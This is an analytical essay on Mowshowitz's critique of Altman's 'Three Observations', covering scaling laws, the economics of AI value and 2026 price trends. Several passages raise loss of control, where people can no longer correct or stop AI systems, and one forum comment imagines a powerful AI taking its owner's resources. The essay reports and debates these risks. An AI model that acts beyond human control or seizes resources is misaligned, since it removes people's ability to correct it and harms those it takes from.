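# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Sam Altman's "Three Observations"

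## What Altman claimed and how Mowshowitz answered

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 9 February 2025 he published *Three Observations* on his personal blog, a short essay about the economics of artificial intelligence and the kind of society he expects it to lead to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, answered within days. His reply opens a longer post on OpenAI, which must date from 10 February or later because it also covers Elon Musk's bid that day for part of the company. Mowshowitz is an independent commentator who has also commented publicly on covid. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, he discussed his career in the card game Magic, professional gambling and equities trading.

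Mowshowitz disputes little of Altman's economics. He criticizes Altman for how he uses it, and above all for not mentioning any danger from the technology itself.

Mowshowitz also reasonably treats the essay as a statement of OpenAI's intentions. Altman writes "we" almost throughout, thanks three OpenAI colleagues for reading drafts, and says in a footnote that his use of the term AGI does not change the company's relationship with Microsoft. The technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that this personal post reads rather like an official one.

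### Altman's case

Altman concedes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term, and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He places it in a line of tools that includes electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet, with each generation building on the last one's work. He adds that this time may be different in another sense, because the growth ahead looks astonishing and people can now imagine curing all diseases.

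Altman first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it: data, training compute (the computation a developer spends once to build a model) and inference compute (the computation it spends each time somebody uses the model). Every equal gain therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step up takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. But Altman stresses that the gains are continuous and predictable, and that the scaling laws behind them have held over many orders of magnitude. These laws are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows, so a company can plan an enormous purchase with some idea of what it will get.

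Altman next claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Developers charge for their models by the token, roughly a short word or part of one, and he points to a drop of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, chips would improve by a factor of four, while the cost of AI would fall by a factor of a thousand at Altman's rate. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted this passage on the day the essay appeared.

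Altman's argument depends most on his remaining observation, that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed percentage rate per step. Without this claim, the logarithmic curve would be a reason to stop spending at some point, because each step costs a multiple of the one before. If the value of each step grows faster than its cost, that point never arrives. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

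To show what the money would produce, Altman describes a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. It can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It has no great new ideas, needs a lot of supervision, and is surprisingly bad at some things. This amounts to a fairly junior colleague, but Altman asks the reader to imagine a thousand of them, or a million, and then the same in every field of knowledge work. He thinks AI may spread as the transistor did, into almost every part of the economy, with the gains so widely shared that people hardly think about the companies that make it.

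Altman is more tentative about policy. The technical road looks "fairly clear" to him, but he thinks public policy and collective opinion matter a great deal. He gives this as one reason OpenAI launches products early and often, so that society and the technology have time to adapt to each other. He mostly leaves implicit how this would help. Presumably people who have experience with weak systems will make better rules for strong ones than people whose first experience is with a strong system.

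Altman also expects that developers will have to give people more control over the technology than in the past, including by open-sourcing more of it. For AI models, that usually means publishing the weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Altman accepts that safety and individual empowerment are in tension and that some decisions about AGI safety will be unpopular. He still wants to move towards empowerment overall, because he thinks the other likely path is that authoritarian governments use AI for mass surveillance and control of their populations.

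Altman also does not assume that the benefits will spread by themselves. He writes that technology has tended to improve health and prosperity on average but does not guarantee more equality. He thinks the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong and may need early intervention. He expects many goods to become much cheaper, while luxury goods and land may become much more expensive. He suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he thinks relentless price cuts might achieve much the same. By 2035, he writes, anyone should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined, and everyone should have "unlimited genius" to direct as they like.

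At its strongest, Altman's argument is about power as much as growth. He expects investment to continue because it is profitable, and AI capability to spread as it gets cheaper. The open questions are who gets to use it and how suddenly society has to cope. Altman's answers are early release and cheap universal access, and readers who fear a surveillance state more than a malfunctioning AI have good reason to like them.

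### The reply

Mowshowitz opens by accusing Altman of pretending not to understand something he used to understand, that making things smarter than humans is unlike any other technology and poses an existential risk to humanity. He writes that even when Altman says "this time it's different", he now means only that this time is better. Mowshowitz thinks Altman leaves out another difference, which is that AI is already moving from tool to agent, and from there towards entities that compete with people and eventually beat them at everything except being human. The comparison with electricity and the transistor fails at that point because neither pursues goals.

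Mowshowitz is equally curt about Altman's forecast that in a decade perhaps everyone will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. He objects that the atoms for this are not available. He grants that he can guess what Altman meant, and his objection takes the sentence very literally, but there is a real distinction behind it. Cheap intelligence gives a person more thinking to direct, while most large accomplishments also need land, materials and other people's cooperation. Altman partly concedes this in his own remark about the price of land.

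Mowshowitz's response to the three observations is surprisingly mild. He says that even if we accept the scaling claim in full, we learn less from it than we might think. A curve relating resources to capability does not show what a system will do with its capability, or whether its makers can control it. He expects prices to fall faster than Altman's stated trend if capabilities keep improving, and to keep falling for a while even if capabilities mostly stall. He has doubts about the claim on value, because "linear" intelligence is hard to define and because many jobs need only a certain level of intelligence, so a genius does them hardly better than anyone else. He agrees that for other purposes, returns become dramatic once a system passes the necessary threshold.

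Mowshowitz objects to the word "socioeconomic". Altman says that if the observations hold, the impacts on society will be significant, and Mowshowitz compares this to saying that a nuclear bomb would have a significant impact on a neighbourhood's nightlife. He considers the virtual coworker the least imaginative picture available, because it adds AI workers and leaves everything else the same. This criticism has some merit, since a million engineers whom nobody had to hire would change the firm that ran them and its competitors, and probably the research that leads to the next model. But Altman says elsewhere in the essay that the long-term changes will be huge, so the criticism fits the coworker example better than his whole forecast.

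Mowshowitz asks why Altman states his optimism as fact rather than as an aspiration or a possibility. This is partly unfair, because the essay is full of "perhaps", "may" and "should". But Altman's hedges concern how large the benefits will be and how evenly they will be shared. Apart from authoritarian surveillance, he describes no way the project as a whole could end badly.

The harshest passage evidently answers Altman's remark that the technical road looks fairly clear. Mowshowitz calls this a lie about the most important question there is. The two men may mean different things. If Altman meant the road to more capable models, his scaling observation supports him. Mowshowitz takes the remark to cover the whole technical problem, including alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. On that problem, Altman's later writing supports Mowshowitz.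 In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay from June, Altman (2025) listed solving the alignment problem as the first step still to take, and making superintelligence cheap and widely available as the second. In February he had described only the second step. Mowshowitz replied to the June essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, where he thanked Altman for publishing it but objected again that things are very clearly not fine by default.

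Mowshowitz also gives Altman no credit for his one sentence about safety. He paraphrases it as an announcement that OpenAI will do something dangerous and very unpopular, against the wishes of people in America and everywhere else, because otherwise China wins. Altman names no country, and his sentence could also mean nearly the opposite, that OpenAI will impose safety limits its users dislike.

Mowshowitz's complaint about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, is better supported. He correctly points out that Altman never mentions the possibility, even to dismiss it or to argue that the risk is worth taking. The only loss of autonomy Altman mentions is the kind that a government imposes on its citizens.

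Last, Mowshowitz supposes that the world reaches Altman's picture of 2035 without everyone dying or losing power on the way, and asks how it could work even in theory. He asks why anyone would dare to make an important decision personally when an unlimited genius could make it better, and what happens when people set their geniuses to fight each other. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar problems in a thread titled *Altman blog on post AGI world*. One wondered what would protect the owner of a cheap, friendly AI from a much more powerful one that tried to take the owner's resources, perhaps by entirely legal means. Another found universal access a broadly reasonable goal, provided one assumes that alignment succeeds. Mowshowitz is not willing to assume that, and he sees no plan in the essay except building AGI and having faith.

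### The rest of the post

The other two parts of Mowshowitz's post deal with OpenAI's conduct and explain some of his impatience. One responds to OpenAI's statement, at an AI summit that month, that it would build AI to complement workers rather than replace them, and that this was a design choice. Mowshowitz agrees that an individual developer can choose this, but argues that the choice would not survive competition, because any person, company or country that used AI only to assist humans would lose to rivals that did not. He thinks only international coordination could prevent that. He would welcome such coordination, but notes that OpenAI would then have to call for it. Altman's virtual coworker is already hard to reconcile with the promise, since an AI that does most of a junior engineer's work looks very much like a replacement for one.

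Mowshowitz also discusses OpenAI's ownership. A nonprofit foundation controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and by Mowshowitz's account Altman planned to buy the foundation out for about $40 billion while the company's valuation rose to $260 billion. On 10 February Musk offered the foundation $97.4 billion for its stake, which the nonprofit specialist Rose Chan Loui discussed in *Emergency pod Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*. Mowshowitz thinks Musk designed the offer to fail and to drive up the price Altman would have to pay. He also opposes Musk's stated aim of returning OpenAI to open models, writing that publishing the weights of its models would endanger American national security. This puts him at odds with Altman's essay too, which leans toward open weights.

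Both men accept that AI will probably become more capable and much cheaper, but they disagree about what follows. Altman concludes that investment should increase and that the economic change will be enormous but manageable, while Mowshowitz thinks the same trends lead to systems that compete with people. They also disagree about who benefits from cheap AI. Altman trusts low prices, and perhaps a compute budget, to spread the gains; Mowshowitz doubts that ordinary people would keep any real say in a world of competing geniuses. They disagree most about whether anyone knows how to build such AI safely, and whether a company may legitimately build it on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

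## Does more spending buy more intelligence, and is it worth it?

Altman's forecast of ever larger investment depends on both his claim about logarithmic returns and his claim about super-exponential value. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### What extra compute buys

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on a difficult exam after a $10 million training run, and each tenfold increase in cost adds ten percentage points. Then $100 million buys 50%, $1 billion buys 60% and $10 billion buys 70%. The first ten extra points cost $90 million and the last ten cost $9 billion. Returns like these are called logarithmic. Plotted against cost, the scores form a straight line if the horizontal axis goes up in multiples of ten, and a curve that soon flattens if it goes up in equal dollar steps.

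The scaling laws that Altman appeals to measure loss, a model's error when it predicts text, rather than exam results or intelligence. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of compute, with a tiny exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this means in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which came out four weeks before Altman's essay. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, it grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much, and ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%.

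Later work found slightly worse returns to compute. Ord points out that in the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, loss falls more slowly with added compute than a pure power law predicts. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the relation as L = E + KC^(−κ), where L is the loss, C is compute, K and κ are fitted constants, and E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The closer a model comes to the floor, the more compute each further reduction takes.

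The logarithm also appears in benchmark scores. When OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high school students. Each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, in training or in use, accuracy rose by about the same amount. Over a few factors of ten, a power as small as 1/20 is hard to tell from a logarithm, so people easily confuse the two. But an exam score cannot rise above 100%, and it depends on which questions the examiners chose.

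Lu stresses that a scaling law relates changes in loss to changes in compute and does not guarantee any particular level of capability for a given budget. When Altman writes that intelligence roughly equals the log of resources, he extrapolates from prediction errors and test scores to intelligence in the ordinary sense, which nobody has measured directly. The extrapolation is reasonable, since users plainly noticed the improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by Ord's figures each new model took about 70 times as much compute as the last. But when Altman cites the accuracy of scaling laws "over many orders of magnitude", that accuracy applies to predictions of loss.

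Ord concludes that the scaling laws are impressively smooth but show that scaling is poor, though predictable. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. He thinks this lowers the compute needed at every level of performance without changing how steeply it rises from one level to the next. Lu concludes that progress can continue only if engineers keep doubling the efficiency of chips, software and model designs.

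Ord's Forethought essay also contains the best argument for Altman's side. Financial returns may scale well with spending even though accuracy scales badly. A system that could replace more than half of all human labour would justify enormous spending. If financial returns grew faster than spending, we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could, which looks a lot like today's industry. Revenue from each generation of models could then fund the next until power, chips or data ran short. Ord offers this as a possibility, while Altman asserts something even stronger in his third observation.

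### When the investment pays

Neither Altman nor Mowshowitz nor Ord combines the two claims in a formula, so the short derivation below is not theirs. It shows how much depends on a number that nobody has established.

Let R stand for resources and I for intelligence, and write the first observation as I = k ln R, where k is the amount of intelligence that a given proportional increase in resources buys. Suppose that value V grows exponentially with intelligence, so that V = e^(bI). Putting the first formula into the second gives

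V = e^(bk ln R) = R^(bk).

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value is proportional to resources raised to the power bk. Doubling spending more than doubles value if bk is greater than 1. If bk is less than 1, value less than doubles, and eventually an extra dollar returns less than a dollar.

In two hypothetical versions of AI, value grows exponentially with intelligence. Every tenfold rise in spending multiplies value by 5 in the first, so bk is about 0.7, and by 20 in the second, so bk is about 1.3. The starting values in this table are arbitrary.

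| Spending ($ billion) | Value if each tenfold rise multiplies it by 5 ($ billion) | Value if each tenfold rise multiplies it by 20 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,000 |

The first version is very profitable early on, but it is best to stop at about $30 billion, and anyone who spends $1 trillion loses half of it. The second loses money on the first $1 billion, breaks even at $10 billion and keeps improving without limit. An investor who had seen only the first two rows would probably have backed the wrong one, so early profits or losses do not show whether investment should continue.

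Altman claims that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. One simple function that does this is V = e^(cI²), which equals R raised to the power ck² ln R. This exponent increases with R and eventually passes any fixed number, including 1. Value then outgrows every fixed power of resources, so Altman's conclusion holds, at least once R is large enough.

But "eventually" could be a long way off. If successive tenfold increases in spending multiplied value by 1.5, 3.4, 7.6 and 17, value would be super-exponential, yet it would grow more slowly than spending through the first three increases, a thousandfold in all. Altman's forecast is about the near future, so he needs the curve to be steep enough at today's level of spending. He doesn't need super-exponential value for that, since plain exponential value with bk above 1 would be enough.

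Mowshowitz replied that even if we fully accept the first observation, we can conclude less from it than we might think. The algebra supports him on the economics, because the first observation is about k, and whether to keep investing also depends on b.

### What "linear intelligence" could mean

Mowshowitz doubts the third observation because linear intelligence is hard to define. He gives this objection only one sentence, but it is stronger than that suggests, because the observation, taken alone, cannot be true or false until somebody chooses a scale for intelligence. If we measure intelligence as J = e^I instead of I, then V = e^(bI) becomes V = J^b, which is a power law instead of an exponential, even though the same spending still produces the same value. We could even measure a model's intelligence by the value it creates, which would make value linear in intelligence by definition.

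Researchers often make this kind of choice. The nonprofit METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In a 2026 report on whether progress has accelerated, the research group Epoch AI takes the natural logarithm of METR's figure, which makes progress approximately linear. Without the logarithm, the same progress is exponential. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no more reason to treat one scale as the linear one than the other.

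Altman's argument lacks evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), where readers questioned Ord about his essays, Ben West asked whether anyone had such evidence. He reasoned that if a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, as a constant hourly wage would imply, then doubling the length of task a model can handle could never justify more than doubling the cost. West found the assumption implausibly simple, and it probably is, because a system that can finish a whole project saves its user from dividing the project up and checking each piece.

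Altman could reply that his first and third observations together supply a scale, on which one unit of intelligence is the gain from multiplying resources by a fixed factor. The third observation then means that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by more than the previous one did. This is clear and testable in principle, so Mowshowitz's objection does not defeat the pair of claims. It does show how strong the third observation is, and Altman's essay gives no evidence for it.

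Mowshowitz also said that many jobs need only a certain amount of intelligence, while other tasks have thresholds beyond which the returns are dramatic. In both cases, the value of AI on a single task is low until the model is good enough, then jumps, and after that extra intelligence adds little. The total value of AI across all tasks can keep accelerating even though its value on each task levels off, provided that the harder tasks are together worth far more than the easier ones.

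By late 2026 there was evidence for both halves of this. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, is already not worth its price for many tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought the model would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form a computer can check. This is a good example of a threshold, because a formal proof with a gap is not a proof, so a model that almost completes one is worth much less than a model that does.

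This is roughly the pattern Mowshowitz described in February 2025. It doesn't settle whether more spending is worth it, because fewer tasks still benefit from a better model, and nobody has worked out what those tasks are worth in total.

### Capability since the essay

Altman's expectation of continuous gains has held up well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high. On trend, the best model would have scored about 168 by then, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. The record is at the top of that range, though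 Bogaart and colleagues note that it is only one data point.

Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that the point scale is arbitrary because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only distances between models mean anything. A straight line on this scale could be a curve on another, as with METR's task lengths. A single score also hides a good deal of variation across skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where it trailed an older version of Fable.

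The index also plots capability against time, not spending. Bogaart and colleagues report that the quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. So capability growth sped up while computing growth slowed. World capacity is a crude proxy for the computing that goes into any one model, but the comparison suggests that a new method, reasoning, raised the capability each dollar bought, which would mean a higher k in the formula above. If so, money explains only part of the progress since Altman wrote, and a plan to multiply spending will do worse without another such method.

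Ord suspects it may not arrive in time. In February 2026 he expected scaling to matter perhaps half as much to progress as it had since 2020, partly because the cost of running models was rising steeply. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and a more noticeable one from 2027. The first prediction looks wrong so far, and it is too early to judge the second.

Altman's forecast of a junior virtual engineer, good for tasks of up to a couple of days, has also held up well, including his predictions about its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Companies choose their best cases for launch announcements, but these go beyond anything in Altman's example. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI,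 defining AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important areas.

The weaknesses show up in ordinary work. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65%. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, yet Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on this work. If two models with similar index scores can differ this much in usefulness, a rising index is weak evidence of rising value.

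### Revenue and output

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to connect compute with value by publishing one chart of its compute and another of its revenue, each roughly tripling every year. When West asked about these charts, Ord replied that if compute were causing the revenue, the exponent linking them would be almost exactly 1, the borderline between increasing and diminishing returns. He found this too neat for such a messy relationship. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. His explanation is more plausible, since OpenAI has never run the experiment that would show which explanation is right.

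OpenAI's results since then are consistent with either view. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). This was almost 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

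These figures imply that costs, on the same adjusted basis, rose by about 25% while revenue rose by about 50%. An optimist could see this as the start of the table's right-hand column, although one quarter's growth rates are weak evidence of what the next tenfold increase in spending would return, because the quarter's costs include research on models that OpenAI has not yet sold and its revenue comes largely from earlier spending. OpenAI's losses are also a poor guide to the whole industry. Dina puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at $16.96 billion and its operating loss at only $567 million, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

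Even with perfectly clear accounts, revenue would only partly test Altman's claim, because he wrote about value to society. A customer who pays $20 for something worth $500 to them adds only $20 to revenue. Competition can widen that gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, so a developer may deliver far more while earning only a little more. Revenue can also overstate value. Some companies pay for AI in the hope of gains that never come, and others use it to take customers from each other. Revenue also leaves out harms to people outside the transaction.

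Measures of output avoid some of these problems, and the results so far are sobering. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. When writing code gets faster, the other steps in making software, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it, limit how much gets released. Release counts don't measure value directly, and a single release may now contain more than it used to. Still, these results are far from showing that value grows faster than capability, even in the field where AI agents are strongest.

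Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) that capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, but that changes in people and organizations will mostly set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, the gap between code and releases is partly a delay, and much of the value of today's models will arrive after firms have reorganized around them. Altman could accept that, since he wrote that the world would not change all at once. But the delay is harder on OpenAI than on society, because OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses in the meantime.

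## Falling prices and who benefits from them

Altman's claim about prices is easier to test than his claim about value, because developers publish what they charge. His estimate that prices fall tenfold a year has held up well, although his example names the wrong model. His hope that low prices will spread the gains is less well supported.

### The 150-fold example

Altman's example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens, the text a user sends, and output tokens, the text the model writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the input prices below, and the website Live in the Future gives the output prices. The blended price counts three input tokens for every output token, which reproduces the single prices Epoch AI lists for these models.

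| Price per million tokens | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $30 | $5 | $0.15 |
| Output | $60 | $15 | $0.60 |
| Blend | $37.50 | $7.50 | $0.26 |
| Fall in the blend since GPT-4 | – | 5-fold | about 140-fold |

Altman's figure of a 150-fold price drop fits the smaller GPT-4o mini, not GPT-4o. Mini's input price was 200 times lower than GPT-4's and its output price was 100 times lower, so 150 is a fair summary.

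Altman's example of a 150-fold price drop in 16 months works out to about 43-fold a year (150^(12/16)). He probably had in mind GPT-4o's real price drop, which was fivefold in 14 months, or about fourfold a year. His general rule of tenfold a year falls between the two. Moore's law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months, is about 1.6-fold a year (2^(12/18)).

But the rule is about the cost of "a given level of AI", and these three models are not at the same level. Live in the Future lists mini at 82% and GPT-4 at 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but mini at 87% and GPT-4 at 67% on the programming test HumanEval. The rule requires a constant-capability price, which is the lowest price for which a buyer can get a fixed level of performance at a given date.

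How far prices have fallen depends on the test. In Epoch's data, the cheapest model to match GPT-4 on MMLU by mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a price 17 times lower than GPT-4's. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, Gemini 1.5 Flash had beaten GPT-4 by May 2024 at a price almost 290 times lower.

Price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, so the price per token alone would have suggested that AI was getting more expensive.

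### How fast the price of a given level falls

Before Altman's essay, the venture capital firm a16z had already found that his rate, a tenfold fall each year, fitted the price of two fixed MMLU scores fairly well. In March 2025, a month after the essay, Epoch AI published a far wider range of rates. Its researchers chose scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, then tracked the token price of the cheapest model that could match each score. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and by 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on the science exam. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last. It has since acknowledged that this work did not account for reasoning models, and that developers who train their models to do well on benchmarks may have distorted the results.

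Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by calculating what each model cost to run on the whole exam. They multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they estimated how fast the cost fell for models with equal scores. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, it fell five- to tenfold a year. The result for software engineering was similar, but it is based on only 19 models.

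Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition leaves hosts little room for a markup. The researchers isolated the price trend for these models and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The distinction matters because a company can cut its profit margin only so far, while algorithms may keep improving.

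The most recent measurement is slightly above Altman's rate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A summary of the work, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), puts the annual fall at 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on the science exam at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

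Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. It falls 75-fold a year when the level is first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until its competitors catch up.

All these studies measure the price of exam answers. A reader named Mira commented under the summary that real work also means paying for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of a finished, checked task to fall much more slowly. Mira is probably right, because a person's time does not get 13 times cheaper each year.

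Mowshowitz had predicted that prices would fall faster than Altman's trend if capabilities kept improving. Capabilities did improve, and this plausibly lowers prices because developers use their best models to train smaller ones to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Roodman's 13-fold figure mildly supports Mowshowitz's prediction, but it is an average that starts two years before he made it, and Roodman and Bye cite coarser evidence of a similar rate going back to 2021. If that evidence is right, Altman's figure was a little low from the start, and the decline did not speed up after he wrote.

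The data show that prices are falling very fast, but not that the decline is clearly accelerating. The slowdown with age probably explains why the 900-fold rates in Epoch's earlier study look like acceleration. A performance level that models reached only a few months ago has been through only its steep early phase, so prices will always seem to be falling fastest for the newest levels. Du's index of quality per dollar suggests a slowdown, with a fourfold gain during 2024 and almost none in the year after. That second figure is hard to reconcile with the other studies, though, and Du's price history has only 62 entries. The decline is also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath barely moved for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

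Mowshowitz also expected prices to keep falling for a while even if capabilities mostly stalled. Capabilities haven't stalled, so this prediction remains untested. The price of a capability level first reached two years ago still falls by a factor of almost five each year, which gives his prediction some support. But newer and better models contribute to that fall, and there would be fewer of them in a stall.

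### Why the newest models stay expensive

While any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, the best level available gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned longer. On the science exam, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. Du finds a similar pattern in list prices, with cheap models halving in price about every 13 months and flagship models showing no steady decline.

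Ord thinks this burden will last. Developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. In Epoch AI's restatement, Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but someone has to pay for the longer outputs each time the model is used.

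Ord also cited OpenAI's chart of o1's mathematics scores. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, he argued, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

Epoch AI replied that the high price of any particular task is temporary. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold annual decline brings the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis and training methods have probably improved since. It concedes that very small models may never be able to do some work, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

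Epoch has the better argument about any fixed task, and the price studies support it. But Ord's point still holds for whatever the newest models have just become able to do, because next year there will be new tasks of that kind, also at high prices. A person who can afford $50 for Epoch's $50,000 job has to wait three years if prices fall tenfold a year, and more than four if they fall fivefold. The wait may not matter much for help with homework, but it matters a great deal in a lawsuit against someone who can pay for the best model today.

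### The price war of 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by early September. The data came from Ramp, a platform that companies use to manage spending. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic had also cut prices.

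Customers were also moving to cheaper models, and the frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. The Ramp average can fall even when no developer changes a price, so it does not track the price of a constant level of capability. Phillips (2026) noted in October, in *The AI boom has a new complication*, that no single token price captures all activity, but that public indexes had fallen sharply.

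Altman's remark that lower prices lead to much more use looks right. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid token use rose 79% in one month while the average price fell 39%. But spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. This is good for customers and awkward for companies that have borrowed to build data centres.

Meanwhile the rent for GPUs, the chips that run AI models, went up. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that developers are paying more to provide AI while charging less for it, which makes lasting profits unlikely soon. Both trends can happen at once because better software gets more work out of each chip. But some of the discount may be a subsidy from investors, as Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, and prices could go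 back up when investors want a return. Subsidy is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since open-weight models also got much cheaper, and the companies that host them compete with thin margins. But that evidence ends in November 2025, before the price war.

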